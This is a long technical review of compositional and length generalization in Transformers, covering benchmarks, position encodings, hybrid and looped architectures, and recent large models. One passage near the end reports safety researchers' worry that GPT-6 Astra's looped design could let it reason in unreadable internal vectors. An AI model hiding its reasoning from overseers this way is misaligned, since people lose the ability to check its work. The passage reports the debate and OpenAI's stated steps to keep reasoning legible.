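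The revised benchmark replaces the position numbers with random ones and accepts any consistent renaming of the variables. It also includes the longer examples, the moved objects and the filler words. Transformers scored 4.5% on phrases that modify the subject, and LSTMs scored 13.4%. Scores rose significantly when the researchers restored the original numbering, so that numbering had also made parts of COGS easier. A model could get a variable right by counting words, without tracking which person or object the variable stood for.

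### New combinations with familiar results

A benchmark can also make a model look more systematic than it is. Sorting the letters of "hockey" and keeping only the vowels gives "eo", and so does keeping the vowels first and then sorting them. If one order is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test contains a new combination of operations but not a new function from input to output.

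Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained three-layer decoders to apply two to six functions in a row to a string of six letters. Direct models output only the final string, while step-by-step models also wrote the string after each function. They trained each kind with either absolute or relative position encodings.

In one dataset, the functions were six random one-to-one lookup tables, so no two sequences of functions had the same overall effect. Direct models got 0% of new sequences right, even with only two functions, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. When the researchers padded the sequences with a function that does nothing, direct models also became nearly perfect, because many test sequences now had the same effect as a training sequence.

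The second dataset used operations such as sorting, keeping the vowels and finding the most common letter. The researchers grouped sequences of operations that gave the same output on at least 1% of random inputs. When no group appeared in both the training and test sets, direct models got 4% right. When every test sequence shared a group with a training sequence, they got 70%. When grouping instead required agreement on at least 95% of inputs, models got 84% even with no group in both sets, because many test sequences still partly matched training sequences. High accuracy on a random split of combinations is therefore weak evidence that a model can combine operations.

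The researchers also varied how often each function occurred at each place in the sequence, and measured the mismatch by

D_pos = (1/k) Σ KL(P_test(T_j) ‖ P_train(T_j))

Here k is the number of functions in a sequence, T_j is the function in place j, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. If there are two functions, and one of them fills a given place in 90% of training sequences but only 10% of test sequences, that place contributes 0.8 · ln 9 ≈ 1.76 to the sum. As the mismatch grew, accuracy fell steadily in both direct and step-by-step models. So writing out the steps helps with new combinations, but accuracy still depends on the places each function filled in training. Step-by-step models also did well on sequences with a different number of functions only when that number was close to the one used in training.

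### How much data and which combinations

If coverage is the problem, more data and larger models might solve it without any special design. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, make the best case for this view, mostly with multilayer perceptrons, plain networks that have no attention. Each of their tasks is a function built from a few of M available modules:

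f(x) = Ω · ReLU(Σ z_k Θ_k x)

The matrices Θ_k are the modules, the numbers z_k determine how much each module contributes, Ω is a fixed output matrix, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With 16 modules, there are 560 ways to choose three. The network receives x and a description of the task, and the test uses combinations of modules it never trained on.

Generalization improved with more training tasks and with wider and deeper networks, even though larger networks have more capacity to memorize. The number of training tasks needed for good predictions grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only linearly in M, whereas memorizing them takes exponentially many. They don't prove that training finds such a compact solution.

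Scale worked only when every module appeared in the training tasks and the modules did not split into groups that never appeared together. Performance fell when some modules were rare, but not when a few were very common. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reached a similar conclusion for vision models in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, finding that the diversity of combinations mattered rather than the amount of data.

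Redhardt and colleagues also found that Transformers needed less data than multilayer perceptrons, so architecture still affected data efficiency. Their main task adds modules together, so the order of the modules doesn't matter, whereas order does matter in SCAN or PCFG, where outputs can also be longer than those in training. The results therefore support scale as a route to some kinds of systematicity, but they don't address productivity.

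Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied a case in which order matters. The model receives three tokens and has to output

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

where f₁ and f₂ are different random tables. Suppose f₁ gives the same middle value for the pairs (3, 7) and (5, 2). The two pairs are then interchangeable, and a model can discover this without ever seeing the middle value. If 3, 7, 1 and 5, 2, 1 have the same output in training, that is one piece of evidence. A model that also knows the output for 3, 7, 4 can then predict the output for 5, 2, 4.

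With 50 possible tokens, 5,000 training examples provided at least one such piece of evidence for every test example. An eight-layer GPT-2 model needed more than this to generalize, and it learned examples with more evidence sooner and more reliably. Its accuracy on new combinations rose sharply to nearly 100% at around 20,000 training examples, about a third of all the combinations available for training.

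Chang and colleagues prove that a learner relying only on such substitutions needs about n^c training examples for n tokens, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

and k is the number of pieces of evidence it requires for each pair. In their experiments c was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens required almost five times as much data. The exponent stayed about the same from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. This doesn't contradict Redhardt's results, because a larger network can make better use of shared structure when there is some, but random tables contain little beyond the substitutions.

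When x₂ affected the second step directly as well as through the first, the model didn't generalize fully under the usual training schedule, even with 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations in the training data. The pairs (3, 7) and (5, 2) are no longer interchangeable in this case, because the 7 and the 2 affect the second step differently. The model can only substitute pairs that share their second token. Increasing the model's size to 1.5 billion parameters hardly helped. After 36,000 passes through the data, accuracy reached 96%, but the model had formed a separate internal vector for the same middle value for each x₂, rather than a single one it could reuse.

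### Learning from other tasks

Training can also reward systematicity directly. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained an ordinary Transformer on a changing stream of compositional tasks, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. If "jump" means one thing in one training episode and something else in the next, memorizing a translation doesn't help, so the network has to infer what the word means in the current episode and combine it with the meanings of the other words.

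Lake and Baroni conclude that networks can reach human-like systematicity when training optimizes them for it, and they present this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Six years earlier, they had used SCAN to show how badly networks generalize after ordinary training. The newer result is strong evidence that a standard architecture doesn't rule out systematicity. But whoever designs the training episodes decides which elements can be recombined and how, so part of the inductive bias comes from the training tasks. A network trained on a single fixed dataset doesn't get that bias.

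Training on a related task can also help a model handle longer inputs. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained six-layer decoders with RoPE on several tasks at once, using longer inputs for some tasks than for others. The table lists five of their task combinations.

| Main task | Longest training input | Related task | Longest training input |
|---|---|---|---|
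| Addition | 16 digits | Addition without carries, and marking the carries | 32 digits |
| Addition | 16 digits | Subtraction | 32 digits |
| Copying | 16 characters | Finding what follows a repeated string | 32 characters |
| Reversing and switching case | 16 characters | Reversing, and switching case | 32 characters |
| Searching a maze with backtracking | 32 nodes | Finding the shortest path | 64 nodes |

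Models trained only on the main task failed just beyond its training length. Models trained on the related task as well often succeeded up to roughly the length at which they could still do the related task. But addition didn't improve when the second task was to copy the first of two longer numbers, and copying didn't improve when the second task was reversal, even though the models had processed longer inputs in both cases. This is further evidence that unfamiliar positions are only part of the problem.

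The models seem to transfer a way of finding and combining the right tokens. Cai and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head with its average and measured how much accuracy each task lost. Pairs of tasks with better transfer tended to depend on the same heads. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether forcing the tasks to share heads would improve transfer.

When a model learned addition alongside the two carry tasks, its accuracy at 17 to 32 digits fluctuated widely during training and differed between random seeds, much as in earlier addition experiments. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, where the model had no training on either addition or the carry tasks. Transfer also weakened when one task's training inputs were more than about twice as long as the other's. The related task supplies examples of the right procedure at lengths missing from the main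 task's data, so training still requires long examples of a similar task.

### Writing out the steps

When a model writes intermediate results, a new combination becomes a series of familiar steps, which explains the gap between 0% and near-perfect accuracy on the random lookup tables. Writing these results also reduces the amount of training data needed. In a three-step version of Chang and colleagues' task, it lowered the exponent c from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of tokens required 3.4 times as much data instead of six times. When one token affected two steps, writing the intermediate results raised accuracy but didn't make it perfect.

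The steps themselves can be hard to carry out on longer inputs. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, a scratchpad helped only on addition, and the position encoding still mattered. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) introduces a format in which every step is nearly the same simple task. The idea comes from the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. At each step, the model writes out the whole tape again with a small edit.

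For 4324 + 139, it writes the following lines. The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column it is working on. The parentheses contain the carry and the answer so far.

| Text | Calculation |
|---|---|
| `4324+139` | |
| `432e+13j (1,3)` | 4 + 9 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 |
| `43c+1d (0,63)` | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| `4d+b (0,463)` | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| `e+^ (0,4463)` | 4, with no digit left in the second number |
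| `4463` | |

Each line copies the previous one, drops the digits already used, marks the next pair and adds one digit to the answer. The arithmetic is the same for numbers of any length, but longer numbers require more text to be copied, so a model that can copy longer strings should be able to add longer numbers.

Standard encodings often fail at copying longer strings, and Hou and colleagues therefore used Hard-ALiBi, an encoding that Samy Jelassi and colleagues had developed for this purpose. It gives some heads a strict window:

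b(i, j) = 0 if j > i − m, and −∞ otherwise

A head with m = 3 can attend only to the current token and the two before it. The remaining heads have no position encoding and can attend to all the visible text. In the addition model, six of the 16 heads in each layer had windows of one to six tokens. Together, the two kinds of head suit a variant of the induction-head method in which the model matches the last few tokens instead of only one.

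The models had 150 million parameters and trained on inputs of up to 50 digits or data points. The last task in the table is to find a line of best fit by gradient descent, one data point at a time. Answers within a small rounding error count as correct.

| Task | Test length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication by a three-digit number | 100 digits | 97% |
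| Linear regression | 80 data points | 95% |

In the addition comparison, the format generalized well beyond the training length when the model used Hard-ALiBi. The researchers chose the number of windowed heads by trying several values, and results on long numbers varied considerably between seeds. During testing, the model kept only the most recent 500 tokens, the same number as in training. This probably helped, because attention never spread over more tokens than in training, although the model had to copy from farther back.

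Any algorithm can be written as a Turing machine, so the format could in principle work for every algorithmic task. Hou and colleagues prove that a short program in a version of RASP can simulate Turing machines for many steps if the tape stays within its original length and no string of n tokens occurs twice, since a repeat would make the copying ambiguous. They also trained models on ten random machines with tapes of up to 50 symbols, and the models predicted the next tape almost perfectly on tapes two to three times longer.

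But that test covered only a single step, and even rare errors would add up over a long run. The text also gets very long. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 100 lines averaging roughly 150 digits each, or about 15,000 digits in total, to produce an answer of about 100 digits. Hou and colleagues regard their results as evidence that length generalization is possible, and leave practical methods to later work.

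### What still depends on the architecture

The case that architecture is not to blame for poor generalization is strongest for COGS. Longer training, simpler notation and longer examples removed most of ordinary Transformers' failures on familiar words in new roles and on deeper nesting. The case is also strong for systematicity in general, since suitable training episodes or written intermediate steps can produce it without changing the architecture.

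Other failures remained after these changes. Transformers trained with random variable names still scored 4.5% on phrases that modify the subject, and direct models couldn't combine random lookup tables at all. An architectural change can help with lookup tables. The Neural Data Router applied ten in a row without writing out intermediate results. Written steps and repeated layers both let a model reuse an operation, but written steps need training data that contains the intermediate results.

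Generalizing to longer inputs often requires changing both the data and the architecture. Turing Programs reduce a long computation to copying, and Hard-ALiBi makes the copying generalize. In Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models, performance dropped more with absolute position encodings than with relative ones when functions moved to unfamiliar positions, especially when the functions were lookup tables. Balanced training data would have hidden much of this difference.

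The training data can reverse the ranking of two encodings. NoPE did better than RoPE in Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, where each model learned a single task. But when Cai and colleagues removed RoPE from their models, addition and most of the other main tasks gained less from training on a related task. An encoding that generalizes poorly from short examples of one task may therefore be the better choice for a model that learns many tasks at different lengths.

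## Pretrained and deployed language models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained small networks from scratch and changed one thing at a time. Large language models give weaker evidence about causes, because their developers usually change the architecture, the data and the training together. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a looped model that trained on about 210 billion tokens, mostly web text, and then on another 100 billion that included the training sets of GSM8K, MATH and DROP, three of the benchmarks in its evaluation. The developers removed documents that overlapped with the test questions, but a good score on GSM8K could still come from practice on similar problems rather than the loops. Deployed models can also write out intermediate steps or run a program, so a correct 100-digit sum is weak evidence about the network's position encoding.

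It is hard to tell which inputs are out of distribution for a model trained on trillions of tokens, since few people can check which combinations of facts or words are missing from its training text. Length is an exception because developers know the longest sequence they trained on, so most out-of-distribution evidence from large models concerns contexts longer than those used in training. The most useful studies pretrain several models on the same data, usually with no more than a few billion parameters each.

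### Why RoPE became the default

NoPE did better than RoPE on longer inputs in Kazemnejad and colleagues' small tasks, but few large models have gone without a position encoding. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained NoPE and RoPE models with half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text. The NoPE model had higher perplexity throughout training. Barbero and colleagues had found the same gap in Gemma-style models at the training length, where developers usually compare designs.

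Gelberg and colleagues trace the gap to the start of training. If the input to a NoPE model is one token repeated many times, all its vectors are identical, so every head spreads its attention evenly and the output is the same at every position. Small changes to the query and key matrices don't affect this output, so the matrices receive no gradient. Real text is more varied, but a new model's token vectors consist of small random numbers and lie close together. The researchers prove that attention then stays nearly uniform in every layer of a NoPE model, and that the gradients toward position-based patterns are small.

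RoPE rotates queries and keys by position from the first training step, so a head can quickly learn to attend to the previous token. The measured gradients toward such patterns were larger with RoPE, especially in deeper layers. RoPE's advantage in pretraining is therefore speed, which doesn't imply that the model will handle longer inputs.

### Stretching the context

RoPE models tend to fail abruptly beyond their training length, and the usual remedy is to slow the rotations. If a model trained on C_train tokens has to handle C_test, the extension factor is s = C_test / C_train, and each rotation speed θ_m becomes γ_m θ_m. Three common methods choose γ_m as follows:

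Position interpolation: γ_m = 1/s
NTK-aware scaling: γ_m = (1/s)^(2m/(d−2))
YaRN: γ_m = (1 − κ_m)/s + κ_m

In YaRN, κ_m is close to 1 for fast pairs and close to 0 for slow ones. Position interpolation slows every pair equally. The other two methods leave the fastest pairs almost unchanged and slow the slowest pairs by about the full factor s.

Slowing the rotation matters more for the slow pairs. With queries and keys of 64 numbers, the slowest pair turns by about 0.00013 radians per token. It reaches 0.53 radians over 4,000 tokens and would reach 1.07 over 8,000, an angle that never occurred in training. Halving the speed keeps the angle within the trained range. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token, so it already completes many full circles during training.

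However, slowing the pairs also changes which distance each angle represents. A token 3,000 places back now has the angle that a token 1,500 places back had in training. Large models use the slow pairs mainly to match content, so the change affects the heads that retrieve distant information. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, Gelberg and colleagues found that YaRN hardly changed the attention of a head that worked by position but substantially shifted that of a head that matched content. They argue that no rescaling method can avoid this, because keeping the slowest angles within the trained range requires slowing those pairs by a factor of at least s.

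The researchers then tested YaRN without further training on a needle-in-a-haystack task, in which the model has to find a short fact hidden in a long text. Perplexity stayed steady at up to twice the training length, but the model found the fact only about as often as a model whose input they had cropped to the training length. ALiBi has the same problem, since its good perplexity on long texts didn't require using distant tokens.

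Developers therefore usually train a rescaled model further on long sequences. This can make the longer context usable, but it also puts that length in the training distribution. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, accepts a million tokens. According to codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, it was also trained at that length, so good results there are not length generalization.

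A longer context also doesn't mean a model can carry out an algorithm on longer inputs. Finding one fact takes a single lookup, while adding two 200-digit numbers requires the model to find the right pair of digits at every step. Nevermann and Gros's models got worse at copying over longer delays even at a familiar sequence length. Similarly, a model with a million-token context may have been trained to add only short numbers.

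### Mixing layers with and without RoPE

Some developers now use RoPE in only part of the network. *Rope to Nope and Back Again* analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of RoPE and NoPE and proposes a hybrid. In such designs, the RoPE layers use sliding-window attention, where each token attends only to recent ones, and the NoPE layers attend to the whole text. The model therefore never applies RoPE to distances unseen in training. Hard-ALiBi similarly combines windowed heads with NoPE heads.

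For a controlled comparison in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained models with 376 million, 776 million and 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,000 tokens. Their hybrids combined position-dependent and NoPE components in a three-to-one ratio, either across layers or across the heads within each layer. The position-dependent components used either attention with RoPE or gated linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text and gradually forgets older tokens.

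The hybrids had lower perplexity than the pure RoPE models even at the training length, so developers need not give up ordinary performance to get better extrapolation. In most cases, a ratio of three RoPE heads to one NoPE head worked best both within and beyond the training length, and larger shares of NoPE weakened extrapolation. The researchers' analysis of attention suggests that NoPE heads often attend to the relevant tokens but also to many others, while the position-dependent heads attend more narrowly and reduce this noise.

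The ranking of the hybrids changed with further training. After training on 4,000-token sequences, the models with sliding windows of 128 tokens did best on longer texts. When Liu and colleagues trained all the models on another 5 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000, those with linear attention overtook them. The researchers attribute this to the short windows, and found that widening them helped. Which of two designs does better can therefore depend on whether researchers measure extrapolation or performance after long-context training.

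They also improved extrapolation without further training by limiting linear attention to a sliding window and sharpening the NoPE layers' attention as the text grew, much like the log n scaling in Huang and colleagues' theory. The resulting model scored 100% on a simple needle test at 64,000 tokens, 16 times its training length. This is strong evidence of length generalization, but only for finding a single fact.

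### How a layer without positions can still use distance

A NoPE layer in a hybrid isn't in the same situation as one in a pure NoPE model, because the layers below it pass on information about distance. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain this with a simple case. Suppose a sliding-window layer averages the last w tokens, whose values are unrelated to each other. Two outputs d places apart then have w − d tokens in common, so their cosine similarity is

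1 − d/w, or 0 when d is greater than w

With a window of 128 tokens, outputs 64 positions apart have a similarity of 0.5 wherever they occur in the text. A higher NoPE layer can use these similarities to favor nearby tokens.

In a pure NoPE model, the first layer would average all the tokens so far. The similarity between its outputs at positions i and i − d would then be about √((i − d + 1)/(i + 1)). For d = 64, this is 0.97 at position 1,000 and 0.996 at position 8,000, so the differences that encode distance shrink as the text grows.

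Dawes and colleagues found the predicted pattern in models with up to 350 million parameters. It was present before training and became stronger during it. Smaller windows produced a stronger preference for recent tokens and a lower loss. The finding explains how a hybrid can represent distance without RoPE in its global layers, but the experiments didn't establish that this signal causes the better extrapolation.

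Sebastian Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3 is the first frontier-level model he knows of to use NoPE everywhere. He adds that most recent models that use NoPE, including SmolLM3 and Arcee Trinity, have it only in some layers. Of Kimi K3's 93 layers, 69 use a form of gated linear attention called KDA and 24 use full attention, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The KDA layers still depend on token order, so the model's success doesn't show that the causal mask alone is enough for a large model. In November 2026, its successor, K3.1 Pro, kept the 69 KDA layers and replaced the other 24 with sparse attention, which attends to only part of the text.

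### Removing RoPE after pretraining

Gelberg and colleagues tried to get RoPE's fast training without its problems on longer texts. Their method, DroPE, trains a model with RoPE, removes the encoding from every layer and then continues training briefly at the original context length. In the main experiment, they trained a model on 14 billion tokens with RoPE and then 2 billion without it. Its final perplexity matched that of a model trained with RoPE on all 16 billion, and was lower than that of a model trained without RoPE from the start.

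The table gives the percentage of successful trials on three needle tests at twice the training length. The model must retrieve the facts belonging to several keys in one test, the fact belonging to one key among many in another, and several facts belonging to the same key in the third.

| Model | Several keys | One key among many | Several facts for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
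| RoPE, position interpolation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoPE, NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE, YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Mixed RoPE and NoPE layers | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

The NoPE and DroPE models have the same final architecture and were trained on the same number of tokens. They differ only in whether RoPE was present for the first 14 billion tokens. This is unusually clean evidence that a position encoding can affect the solution a model learns even after the encoding is removed. The effect is clearest on the first test. The two-point difference on the last test is small enough to be due to chance over 500 trials.

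All the scores are low, even though the test texts are only twice as long as the training texts. The mixed model also did no better than NoPE, whereas Liu and colleagues' hybrids extrapolated well. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues trained on about three times as many tokens and adjusted the strength of attention for longer texts.

DroPE also works on existing models. Gelberg and colleagues applied it to a SmolLM model with 360 million parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. The model regained over 95% of its original performance within 5 billion tokens of further training. On five long-context tasks, it averaged 30.5, compared with 19.9 for the original model with YaRN. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, DroPE averaged 26.1 on three tasks, compared with 21.9 for the best rescaling method. But these DroPE models received at least 20 billion tokens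 of extra training and the rescaled models received none, so the comparison is less even than the one in the table.

### Looped language models

Several pretrained models now repeat their layers. Huginn, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters and a central block that can run many times. *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, likens Huginn to a model with 50 billion parameters when it runs enough loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model trained on 28 trillion tokens, runs its stack of 22 layers twice, as Raschka describes. ByteDance's Ouro also repeats its layers.

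These models show that looping can work at scale, but they don't show whether separate layers would have worked better. Several studies from late 2026 test this by training looped and ordinary models on the same data.

Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, trained models at Meta with up to 1 billion parameters and 32 loops on up to 155 billion tokens. At a fixed number of parameters, looping lowered the loss on ordinary text, and repeating the whole stack usually worked best. When computation was limited, repeating only the middle layers lowered the loss more for the computation used. The gains shrank as the number of loops rose, and with very many loops, models got worse or became unstable. Models trained on more tokens tended to benefit from more loops.

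The researchers also gave each loop its own small set of parameters. In a model with 300 million parameters, this increased the non-embedding parameters by 1.1 to 4.3%, and it helped most with four or eight loops. Doubling the number of separate layers increased them by 51.4% but gave a lower loss for similar computation, so looping was better for saving parameters and separate layers were better for using computation efficiently.

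*Loo-P beyond Language* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) looks at whether this disadvantage of sharing weights depends on the task. It introduces a training recipe that adjusts how much each loop changes the internal vectors. With equal computation, the recipe narrowed the gap between shared and separate layers in language modeling but didn't close it.

The results were better for images. A looped model with 34.6% fewer parameters than an ordinary one was more accurate at reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from several views. Another looped model, which generates images from text, had 45% fewer parameters in its main network and did better on two benchmarks after further training, although the model with separate layers still scored better on some measures of image quality. Xu and colleagues suggest that these tasks let a model refine the same image or scene repeatedly, while language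 needs more distinct operations. This would fit the small experiments in which sharing helped on PCFG's repeated operations but slightly hurt on COGS. However, the data, training objectives and architectures also differ between the language and image tasks, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible.

*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a related design that inserts an extra "thought" token after every text token and processes it with the same layers. This achieved 67% of the improvement from doubling the number of layers in one model and 81% in another, with about 48% fewer parameters than the doubled models. Here too, models with separate layers did slightly better than those that reused layers when both ran the same number of layers per text token.

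### Loops in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Most large open models now use this design. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefits of looping such models fade quickly and that earlier work usually settled on two loops.

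They found two causes. The internal vectors grow from loop to loop, which makes training unstable. A router with shared weights also keeps sending a token to nearly the same experts, so later loops repeat much of the earlier computation. Their method, LOOM, shrinks each update, feeds the input back at every loop and carries earlier attention results forward. It also gives every loop its own routers, so different loops can use different experts.

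| LOOM model | Best number of loops | Perplexity, without loops → with loops | Accuracy, without loops → with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million parameters, nearly equal computation | 5 | 18.36 → 16.54 | 38.84% → 39.53% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, more computation with loops | 9 | 9.62 → 7.77 | 42.4% → 47.7% |

The first row is the stronger evidence for looping, because the extra loops had almost no computational advantage. This result seems to conflict with the Meta and Loo-P results, where separate layers did better at equal computation. This may be because LOOM's separate routers let its loops perform different computations while sharing the experts. Perplexity also improved much more than accuracy, which rose by only 0.7 points.

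LOOM's separate routers weaken one argument for weight sharing, that a model could run extra loops on harder problems. A model with nine routers per layer has no trained router for a tenth loop. Similarly, the Meta models with separate parameters for each loop have no trained parameters for extra loops. Separate routers and parameters improve performance at a fixed number of loops but may make extra loops at test time harder to use.

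*Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) changes what one loop passes to the next. In two of its three designs, each loop restarts from the original token vectors instead of the previous loop's output, and reads keys and values that the previous loop computed for earlier tokens. During generation, the model can then process each new token in a single pass, because the results of earlier passes are already in memory. Each token's computation builds on that of the tokens before it, so the chain of dependent computations can become longer than the number of loops used in training.

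The group trained models on 400 billion tokens and compared them with OLMo 3, an ordinary open architecture. One design, U-MoLT, reached the ordinary model's final loss with 1.7 times fewer tokens at 700 million parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, it lowered average perplexity by 0.75 and raised average accuracy on ten tasks by 2.1 percentage points. The looped part does more computation on each training token, so total computation doesn't fall as much as the number of tokens.

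All these studies mainly report loss on held-out text and accuracy on standard benchmarks, which measure how well a looped model fits familiar kinds of data. The evidence that sharing weights across layers helps with new combinations still comes from smaller experiments such as Kohli and colleagues'. A comparable test for a large model would have to withhold specific combinations of facts from pretraining and train a matched model with separate weights for each layer on the same text.

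### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the report compared the approach to Huginn's. The news alarmed some AI safety researchers because looped models can reason in internal vectors, which people can't read the way they read written steps.

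OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected to the report, saying that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the model's reasoning legible (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*). Pachocki promised more details later. He also said that the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4 (机器之心, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*). This limits the number of consecutive steps but doesn't show which layers repeat or how often.

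Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats Astra's looped architecture as a rumor. He also doubts that loops explain Astra's shorter written reasoning, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that combines logic puzzles and generalization, compared with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits research and investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Without a comparison to a matched model that has no loops, the score is not evidence that weight sharing improves generalization.

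### Encoder-decoder models

Nearly all large language models are decoder-only, but the encoder-decoder design has returned in a modified form in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and U-MoLT. Their encoders, unlike the original Transformer's, have a causal mask and process the whole text, including what the model has generated. The decoder layers read the encoder's output and predict the next token. DeepSeek's decoder also attends to nearby tokens through a sliding window, while U-MoLT's reads only from the encoder.

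U-MoLT's decoder doesn't use its own results from earlier positions, mainly to save computation. The model can therefore skip the decoder for every prompt token except the last without changing its prediction. With 4,096 prompt tokens and 64 generated tokens, a small U-MoLT model took 997 milliseconds despite its loops, about the same as the ordinary model's 1,001.

At 700 million parameters, U-MoLT scored 2.5 percentage points higher than OLMo 3, and Zhu and colleagues' version without a separate decoder scored 2.6 points higher than OLMo 3. The separate decoder therefore doesn't seem to be what improved accuracy, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two versions also pass information between loops differently.

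It also doesn't measure how the decoder's form affects performance on longer inputs, because the scores come from ordinary benchmarks. The earlier results on small encoder-decoder models don't answer the question either. In Ahuja and colleagues' grammar experiments, attention in both directions was one of the features associated with failure, and the new causal encoders don't have it. But the new models still generate one token at a time and have to predict when to stop, so they keep the part of decoding that caused much of the difficulty on SCAN.
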